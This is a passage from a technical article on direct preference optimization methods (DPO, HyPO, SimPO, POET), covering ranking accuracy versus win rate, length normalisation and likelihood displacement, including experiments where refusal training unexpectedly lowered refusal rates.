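| Mistral-7B instruct | 35.1 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 24.3 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.9 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

On the two Llama models, the changed term accounts for roughly half of HyPO's improvement over DPO. The version of HyPO in the table also used a stronger reference model and required an extra lead of 10 in log-likelihood for every pair. That version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across the raw and length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, compared with 4.7 points without the two additions.

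HyPO also relies more on the labels than DPO does. If a rater chose the worse answer by mistake and the reference model correctly favours the other, DPO's updates shrink early, while HyPO keeps training the model to prefer the worse answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amplify noise in badly labelled data.

### Does the order of a stored pair matter?

HyPO raised both ranking accuracy and win rate, but the two don't always rise together. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with different values of β. The table gives the models' ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and their length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4, both in percent.

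| β | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: win rate | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5 | 7.6 | 43.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 49.5 | 14.0 | 46.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 51.3 | 13.3 | 48.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 54.4 | 16.1 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 60.5 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 70.4 | 12.4 | 68.0 | Degenerate text |

Ranking accuracy rose at every step, while the win rate peaked and then fell. The Tulu 2 model with the highest ranking accuracy could no longer write usable answers. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β made the probabilities of more tokens differ greatly from those in the reference model, and they suspect these extreme changes destabilise the model.

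Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single DPO run on Pythia-2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to where they started. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures agreed better at larger factors, which keep the model closer to the reference.

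One reason for the split is that a decoder is unlikely to produce either answer in a stored pair. A log-likelihood of −47 corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, so users would notice no difference if that answer traded places with one at −50. Training on the pair helps only if it changes the probabilities of similar answers that the decoder does produce. These side effects are presumably easier to predict when the model changes less.

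The side effects can also be harmful. Suppose that there are only three possible answers and that the third, which is worse than both of the others, isn't in the training data:

| Answer | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third answer | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The trained model now ranks the stored pair correctly, and with β = 0.1 the pair's loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. But if raters always prefer the better answer and ties count as half a win, the trained model's samples beat the reference model's only 39.5% of the time. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding returned the rejected answer before training and now returns the third answer, which is even worse. The pair's loss has no term that would prevent this.

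Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, generalize the argument. They require a measure of quality to respect raters' preferences and to weight each answer by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the raters' preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it gives a stored pair full weight however unlikely the model is to produce its answers. The DPO loss has the same weakness. Drawing fresh pairs from the model during training would fix this, but a lower loss could still come with a lower win rate, because the loss measures how well the model predicts raters' choices rather than how good its answers are.

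Training directly for win rate doesn't reliably produce a high win rate. Zhang and Ranganath tried many versions of this on Pythia-2.8B, and win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Training with the same judge used in the final test didn't reliably help. On Anthropic's data, with the standard form of the reward objective, that judge led to a win rate of at most 55%, while an imperfect reward model reached 70%. How far training had lowered its own loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. For DPO, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of validation loss.

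### Which pairs deserve more weight

Several experiments found that preference tuning works better without the pairs that are hardest to correct, which suggests that correcting wrong pairs is not the main way it improves answers. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained DPO models on half of a dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half. They then discarded the half of all pairs with the highest loss. Training on the rest raised AlpacaEval win rates by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

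Gao and colleagues think that the hardest pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Mislabelling was not the main problem, because swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair but gives less weight to those whose margin has fallen below the reference model's. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.2% to 54.7%. Giving the same pairs more weight did worse than DPO. Yuan and colleagues later reran the method on four models, and it beat DPO on this win rate each time, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

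FocalPO and HyPO define a wrong pair differently, which may make their advice seem opposite. FocalPO counts the pair whose margin rose from −3 to −1 as a success because the margin improved, while HyPO counts it as wrong because it is still in the wrong order. Both would give extra weight to a pair like this. They differ on pairs whose margin has worsened during training, which FocalPO gives less weight.

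Discarding hard pairs may also waste information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defines difficulty by how close the two answers' quality scores are. It reports that DPO does worse on 5,000 close pairs than on 5,000 clear ones, but argues that close pairs are still useful if training handles them differently.

### The case for keeping the reference model

The probability of a text depends on much besides its quality, and comparing it with the probability under the reference model cancels some of those other influences. Suppose two answers are equally well written, but the chosen one correctly names a scientist whose unusual surname lowers its log-likelihood by 10. Under a loss that requires the chosen answer to be more probable than the rejected one, training would have to multiply the ratio of their probabilities by at least 22,000. Much of that increase could come from making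 the surname more probable. The DPO loss falls with any increase in this ratio over the reference model, so training doesn't have to overcome the rarity of the name.

Good samples don't require the right order either. In the earlier example with 1,000 wordings of the right answer, the wrong answer is more probable than any single right wording, so ranking accuracy would be zero on every pair of a right wording and the wrong answer, even though plain sampling almost always gives the right answer.

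Experiments also support keeping the reference model. Liu and colleagues tested DPO with different values of β and compared it with a version that differed only in having no reference model in the loss. That version did no better than DPO with its best β. With that β, DPO also beat ORPO, which uses no reference model and had previously appeared superior. Stronger reference models improved results more, but only when they were similar to the model being trained.

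Differences in hyperparameter tuning may explain many of the reported advantages of newer losses. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave each method the same preparation and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. Every rival they tested then did about as well as DPO or worse. Using a reference model made little difference. Losses that compared the two answers with each other did better than those that scored each answer separately.

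That comparison did not include HyPO. For the losses they reran, Yuan and colleagues tried only two values of β and two learning rates, so some of HyPO's lead could disappear if DPO were tuned as thoroughly. The direct comparison with identical settings doesn't rule this out, because the best β for one loss may not be the best for the other.

Choosing β is harder in practice than in theory. If training is perfect, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. But Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also scales every update. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is exactly β/2, so a very small β can leave the model almost where it began.

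Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The trained model's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.0005 the model barely moved. If training effectively stops once the slope falls to some small value τ, the margin will have improved by

(1/β) × log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

This is largest when β is about 4.6 times τ and shrinks on either side. Common optimisers such as AdamW adjust the size of their updates, which partly hides the effect, although Kruzhilov still found it at very small β. Rescaling the loss removes the direct link between β and update size without changing the optimum.

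Losses from runs with different values of β are also not comparable. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3, the loss on that pair must fall below 0.554 at β = 0.1 before the trained model ranks the two answers correctly, but only below 0.678 at β = 0.01. A developer who picks the run with the lower loss could therefore pick the one that still ranks the pair wrongly.

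## How length and early words distort preference scores

A long answer usually has a lower total log-likelihood than a short one. Length normalisation replaces the total with the average per token, which can reverse the order of two answers:

| | Tokens | Average per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 200 | −0.9 | −180 |
| Rejected answer | 100 | −1.2 | −120 |

The chosen answer has a higher average log-probability per token, with a typical token probability of 41% compared with 30% for the rejected answer. But its total log-probability is 60 nats lower, which makes the rejected answer about 10²⁶ times as probable.

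Plain sampling, exact search and ordinary beam search favour texts with a higher total log-probability, while length-normalised beam search favours texts with a higher average log-probability per token. Greedy decoding uses neither measure, since it never compares finished texts.

The total applies to a single text, not to all texts of a given length. If each of the 100 extra tokens could be either of two equally good words, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the chosen answer, about 11,000 times the number needed to offset each version's lower probability. Plain sampling would then almost always return a long answer, even though the short one would still be far more probable than any single long one.

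### Training on the average

Meng and colleagues built SimPO around the average. If A⁺ and A⁻ are the average log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for a pair is

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × (A⁺ − A⁻) − γ).

The target margin γ sets how far the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. The main experiments used a β of 2 or 2.5 and a γ between 0.3 and 1.6. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair in the table has a loss of −log σ(−0.4), or 0.913. The loss falls to 0.693 when the lead reaches γ/β, which is 0.5 per token.

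The loss at which a pair reaches the right order depends on the reference model under DPO, but is the same for all pairs under SimPO. With these settings, the chosen answer has the higher average log-probability exactly when the SimPO loss is below −log σ(−1), or 1.313. The total log-probabilities can still be in the wrong order. If training raised the chosen answer's average to −0.7, the pair would reach its target margin, but the chosen answer's total would be −140, still below the rejected answer's −120.

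The case for SimPO is that it scores responses by their average log-probability per token, whereas DPO's reward and that average ordered the responses differently in almost half of the training pairs that the reward ordered correctly. SimPO's score also matched the labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's did.

In 2024, SimPO beat DPO in all the comparisons below. The numbers are percentage win rates, corrected for answer length only on AlpacaEval 2.

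| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 67.8 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

Gains in chat sometimes came with losses in mathematics. A later SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. A lower learning rate kept mathematics accuracy at 77.9%, but the win rate reached only 38.8%. Gemma's mathematics accuracy did not fall.

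### One mismatch for another

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO trains the quantity that guides generation, which they describe as approximately the average log-likelihood. Average log-likelihood does guide length-normalised beam search, but they tested their models with other decoders. They sampled the AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard.

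No standard sampler draws texts in proportion to their typical token probability. Such a sampler would be useless, because extra length would not in itself lower a text's weight, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A ten-token string of gibberish with an average log-likelihood of −12 would get a weight of only 0.000006, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token strings, so the sampler would almost always produce gibberish.

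The average can also hide a single token that a sampler will hardly ever produce. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after DPO. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in each answer was typically about 10. In a 200-token answer, a drop of 10 in one token's log-probability lowers the average by only 0.05 but makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less probable.

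SimPO therefore removes the mismatch caused by the reference model but introduces one between average and total. Its gains need another explanation, most likely that it reduces the effect of length bias in the training pairs. When the loss compares totals without a reference model, a longer chosen answer starts far behind (by 60 in the example), and training has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to close the gap. Without length normalisation, SimPO produced long, repetitive outputs, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on the Mistral base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on the instruct model.

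The best evidence comes from adding length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model. On the Mistral base model, whose training pairs had a strong length bias, this raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO's 21.5%. The mismatch with the reference model remained, so removing it can't have been the main source of SimPO's gain over DPO. On the instruct model, whose chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths, the same change lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, and SimPO's lead there remains unexplained.

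Length normalisation has since spread to DPO. According to *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a refinement of SimPO, SimPO inspired the use of length normalisation in Tulu, a family of open models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows the Tulu recipe and applies length-normalised DPO to eight open models.

### Why the first words count for more

Total and average scores both weight every token in an answer equally. But a decoder must produce the answer's first tokens before the later ones matter.

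Suppose a model receives a harmful request and gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.1 and the first token of a harmful answer 0.9. The refusal's log-likelihood is then 2.2 lower after one token. If both responses have 200 tokens and the refusal's remaining tokens average 0.02 higher in log-likelihood, they add 4.0 relative to the harmful answer, so the refusal's total is 1.8 higher. The refusal now has the higher total and average log-likelihood, but greedy decoding still starts the harmful answer, and plain sampling does so in 90% of draws. As on the five-text tree, the more probable text is in the better branch even though the other branch has more total probability.

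Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how early two answers diverge in quality. They cut both answers in 1,000 preference pairs at various points, had two models complete the beginnings, and scored the completed texts with a reward model. The score gap between completions of the chosen and rejected beginnings appeared very early and then grew more and more slowly. The models' predictions are also least certain at the early tokens, but in a long answer the many later tokens dominate the preference score.

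### Cutting both answers to the same length

Their method, POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training), cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains with DPO or SimPO as usual. Total and average always rank two texts of equal length the same way. In the opening example, POET would keep the first 100 tokens of the chosen answer. If these also average −0.9, their total is −90, so the chosen answer now leads the rejected one by both measures.

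Truncating both answers to the same length also removes a side effect of SimPO, which compares average log-probabilities per token. If two answers begin with the same words, those words cancel out of the difference between total log-probabilities. But if one answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, each shared token has a weight of 1/200 in the longer answer's average and 1/100 in the shorter one's. When the chosen answer is the longer one, SimPO's loss therefore falls if the shared opening becomes less probable. After truncation the weights are equal, so the shared words cancel again.

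Xiao and colleagues prove that training DPO on beginnings can lead to the same optimal model as training it on whole answers. The theorem assumes that raters judge a beginning by the reward it has earned so far plus V\*, the value of continuing optimally from that point. For the optimal model π\*, the two add up to

reward so far + V\*(after the cut) = V\*(prompt) + β × log(π\*(beginning | x) / p_ref(beginning | x)).

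Both answers have the same prompt, so V\*(prompt) cancels when raters compare them. This leaves the usual DPO comparison, applied to the two beginnings.

Nobody knows V\*, so POET leaves it out and reuses the raters' preference between the full answers. That preference can be wrong for the truncated pair if the longer answer gets better or worse only after the cut. Xiao and colleagues therefore warn against using POET for tasks such as mathematics, where the last tokens may decide whether an answer is right.

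They argue that the missing value hardly matters because the quality gap between beginnings levels off. But they measure quality by scoring completed answers, so the measure already includes what comes after the cut. A stable gap therefore doesn't show that the missing value is small.

A direct check of the labels is more convincing. A model completed the truncated answer, and a reward model compared the result with the shorter answer. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of cases for Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B, and in 93.8% and 98.5% for two datasets built with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same reward model had produced the original labels for the last dataset, which probably raised the agreement.

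The table shows how POET changed DPO's win rates. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4, so these win rates are not comparable with those in the SimPO table.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: with POET | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base (Zephyr) | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
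| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The model whose Arena-Hard score fell also gave 19% shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2, and its win rate there without length correction fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. Xiao and colleagues attribute such drops to judges' preference for long answers. That is plausible, but Arena-Hard consists of technical problems, and the shorter answers may also have left out something useful.

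Label agreement doesn't reliably predict whether POET will help. With SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate fell by 2.8 points where agreement was 93.8% and rose by 2.0 points where it was 98.5%. But Zephyr, which had the lowest agreement, gained most with DPO.

### Length or early words?

POET both equalises the lengths and removes late tokens. Xiao and colleagues separated these effects on the Mistral base model by keeping only the first part of each answer, measured as a share of either its own length or the pair's common length. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

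| Share kept | DPO, own lengths | DPO, common length | SimPO, own lengths | SimPO, common length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.9 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| 25% | 14.1 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 19.9 |

Equalising the lengths raised DPO's win rate by 11.8 points. Discarding the later half of the remaining tokens then changed it by only 0.2 points. SamPO, a rival method that reduces length bias by scoring a random subset of tokens, reached a win rate of 22.4% without favouring early tokens. D²PO, which gives early tokens much more weight, reached 15.1%. For DPO, most of POET's benefit therefore seems to come from equalising the lengths.

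The pattern is different for SimPO. SamPO didn't improve it, while POET added 4.2 points, so token position may matter for SimPO. But D²PO lowered SimPO's win rate from 20.0% to 12.5%, so giving early tokens more weight is not enough alone.

Early words are most likely to matter in refusals, because the first few often determine whether the model complies. After DPO training on pairs of safer and less safe answers, the Mistral base model gave safe responses to 45.2% of harmful requests without POET and 82.1% with it. The Llama-3 base model improved from 78.3% to 87.3%. The test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. Length could also matter here if the safer answers were usually shorter.

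### Do new losses beat DPO?

Later reruns only partly confirm SimPO's lead. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) puts SimPO ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 54.3% to 46.8%, but slightly behind on Arena-Hard, by 31.5% to 32.7%. On the Llama-3 base model, Xiao and colleagues found DPO ahead on Arena-Hard by 18.6% to 13.5%, whereas Meng and colleagues found SimPO ahead by 23.4% to 15.9%. The two groups used different judges, so the order of two methods can depend on the judge.

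Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives in the same software. Each method trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times on pairs of the model's own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 62% even if all the methods were equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. A selection of the results, under greedy decoding:

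| Loss | Accuracy (%) | p-value against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | below 0.0001 |

No alternative beat DPO after the correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, far less than model size does.

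That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the test because DPO's results varied widely between runs. With five runs each, a method as steady as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li also found that a bug had kept the training data in the same order in every run, and repeated some experiments after fixing it. In the repeats, all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average. The study is good evidence that none of these losses is much better than DPO on this task, but it can't rule out gains of a few points.

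SimPO's poor result may also reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which sets a target lead of 5 in average log-likelihood per token. To meet it, the chosen answer's typical token probability would have to be about 150 times the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues' main settings imply targets between 0.12 and 0.8. Because average log-likelihood can't rise above zero, a lead of 5 would have to come mostly from making the rejected answer extremely improbable.

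With the same β and γ, however, SimPO came first on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Those figures count only answers in the expected format. When the scorer accepted other formats, DPO led by 85.0% to 81.0%. SimPO had apparently improved the model's answer formatting rather than its mathematics.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method much more thoroughly and also found none clearly better than DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same for IPO, KTO, ORPO and another loss, CPO, on the task of writing product reviews.

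But the loss can matter a lot on some tasks. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to extract structured information from patients' messages, where the chosen and rejected outputs differ by only a few edits. On one measure of accuracy, IPO scored 54.5%, DPO 70.2%, and the paper's own method 81.4%. SimPO failed to converge. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports gains over DPO that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction in all 21 comparisons. Its method replaces the choice between two answers with graded scores, so the gains may come from better information as well as a better loss.

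A single benchmark can also miss the damage a loss does. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, which cites Li's result, trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times with length-normalised DPO and an extra term that keeps the chosen answers probable. Partway through training, the model's accuracy at extracting details from company filings seemed to drop to 62%, but it was 99% once the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. By the end, accuracy had fallen by 0.55 points on this task, 3.5 points on writing structured tool calls, and 30 points on sorting requests into five categories.

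## When training makes the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. The table shows a hypothetical case in which training lowers the log-likelihoods of both answers from the earlier DPO example.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −47 | −3 | 0.693 |
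| After training | −55 | −60 | 5 | 0.371 |

The pair is now in the right order and the loss has almost halved, but the chosen answer is 148 times less probable than before.

Probabilities add up to 1, so other texts must have gained what these two answers lost. A decoder would almost never have returned either answer, so users notice only the underlying changes in next-token probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer's entire fall of 5 in log-probability happens at its first token, which had a probability of 0.9. That probability drops to 0.006, and over 99% of sampled answers now begin differently. Raters never compared these new answers with anything, so the loss doesn't limit how bad they can be. If the fall is spread evenly over 200 tokens instead, a token with a probability of 0.9 drops only to 0.88, and greedy decoding still picks it.

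In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-likelihood of chosen answers falls even though the loss has improved. They call the displacement benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if those texts are much worse.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

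Earlier papers attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or models that were too small. Razin and colleagues removed the first two factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the models on the preferred tokens in the usual way, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell during training, averaged over ten runs.

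| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

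When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred token, which a user would hardly notice. When they had similar meanings, much of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, called a hidden embedding. Every token v has its own list W_v, the token's unembedding, and its logit is the product W_v · h (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results). If DPO could adjust each logit separately, it would raise the chosen token's, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the chosen token would always gain. But DPO also moves h, in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which changes the logit of any other token z in proportion to

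W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected).

A toy model with two numbers per token shows the effect. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 0), so that the first number measures how strongly a token denies something. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 0.5), which is mostly a move away from denial. Starting at h = (0, 8) and training only h gives:

| Steps in this direction | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
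|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.633 |
| 3 | 22.3% | 0.01% | 77.7% | 0.523 |

The loss improves throughout, and "No" moves ever further ahead of "Never", but greedy decoding ends up answering "Yes".

Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and training changes the unembeddings too. Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token answers has the same structure. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when its unembedding is similar to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one.

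### Scoring how similar two answers are

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Let a be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer and b the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = a · b − a · a.

For example, if a is (10, 0), a rejected answer with b = (12, 5) scores 20, while one with b = (2, 9) scores −80. The theory predicts that the chosen answer's likelihood falls more when the score is higher. However, the theory assumes that training can adjust hidden embeddings freely, and the score replaces a set of varying coefficients, most of which were positive in practice, with 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score is useful.

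To test the score, the researchers ranked all pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on each subset, with three runs per subset. For all three models, the higher a subset's scores, the further the probability of the chosen answers fell, without exception. It fell a lot in the highest-scoring subset and rose somewhat in the lowest. Two other measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, didn't predict the falls.

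Some of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings for different answers were positive. If they all had the same value c, the score for a chosen answer of n⁺ tokens and a rejected one of n⁻ tokens would be

c × n⁺ × (n⁻ − n⁺).

A 100-token chosen answer paired with a 200-token rejected one would score 10,000c, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000c. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. The comparison didn't include length itself as a rival measure, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of similar content. When Razin and colleagues used the score to filter data, they normalised it by length.

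### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as refusing or complying, and a refusal was always preferred over an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

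| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for requests in the training set, and the drops on held-out requests were similar. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops.

The models refused so often that more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Two refusals differ mainly in wording and tone, so comparing them provides little information about whether to refuse. Training on such a pair can make both refusals less likely and a harmful answer more likely, just as moving away from "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in the toy model. Among Llama's pairs, those with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than those with one of each.

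Pairs of two harmful answers also contributed to the drop in refusals. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers. Razin and colleagues describe the training as meant only to teach refusal, but training a model to prefer one harmful answer to another doesn't encourage it to refuse. Some of the overall drop may therefore come from what the model learned directly from these pairs.

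### Pushing probability into the current favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another route by which chosen answers lose probability. They start with what happens when training only pushes one token down. If the rejected token r has probability p(r) and the step size is η, then

- the logit of r falls by η × (1 − p(r)), and
- the logit of every other token v rises by η × p(v).

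The most probable token therefore gets the largest boost. For a small step, it follows that a token v gains probability only if

p(v) > Σ p(w)² − p(r), summed over all tokens w.

The most probable of the other tokens always passes this test. Whether the others pass depends on how probable the rejected token was. The table shows one step with η = 1 in two cases.

| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
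|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 60% | 68.9% | 40% | 54.2% |
| Second | 25% | 20.2% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Third | 14.9% | 10.9% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.02% | 30% | 13.5% |

Pushing down a token with a probability of 0.1% lowers the combined probability of the second and third most likely tokens by almost nine percentage points, and all of that probability moves to the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When the rejected token is likely, the other tokens share the probability it loses.

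DPO also pushes up the chosen answer's probability, which can offset the squeeze. At the first token where the two answers differ, both tokens follow the same text, so the upward and downward pushes act on the same distribution. After that point, the rejected answer's tokens follow text that the chosen answer doesn't share, so no upward push offsets the squeeze there. Training on one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts, which can spread the squeeze.

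Ren and Sutherland studied where the lost probability goes, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-likelihoods of chosen answers, rejected answers, paraphrases of both and several kinds of unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen answers fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the models were learning the preference. But the log-probability of the model's top token, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63.

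That total comes from following the chosen answer and noting the most probable token at each step. It shows that the distributions became much more peaked, but it isn't the score of a greedily decoded text, because greedy decoding would continue from the tokens it had already picked instead of from the chosen answer. The most probable tokens also reflect the model's existing preferences, not the raters'. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaked distributions help explain why models repeat phrases after long preference training.

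For models that process images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already improbable. DPO shrinks its updates on pairs containing these answers, but often not by enough to prevent the effect.

### Changing the pairs or the preparation

Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Training on human-labelled refusals and harmful answers from a variety of other models also avoided displacement. Both remedies supply pairs whose answers differ in the behaviour the training is meant to change.

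However, filtering discards most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use pairs whose two answers are almost equally likely under the reference model. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines the results into a direction for the next update. Unlike the DPO loss, this check doesn't count a fall in both probabilities as progress. The paper reports higher length-corrected win rates on several model families.

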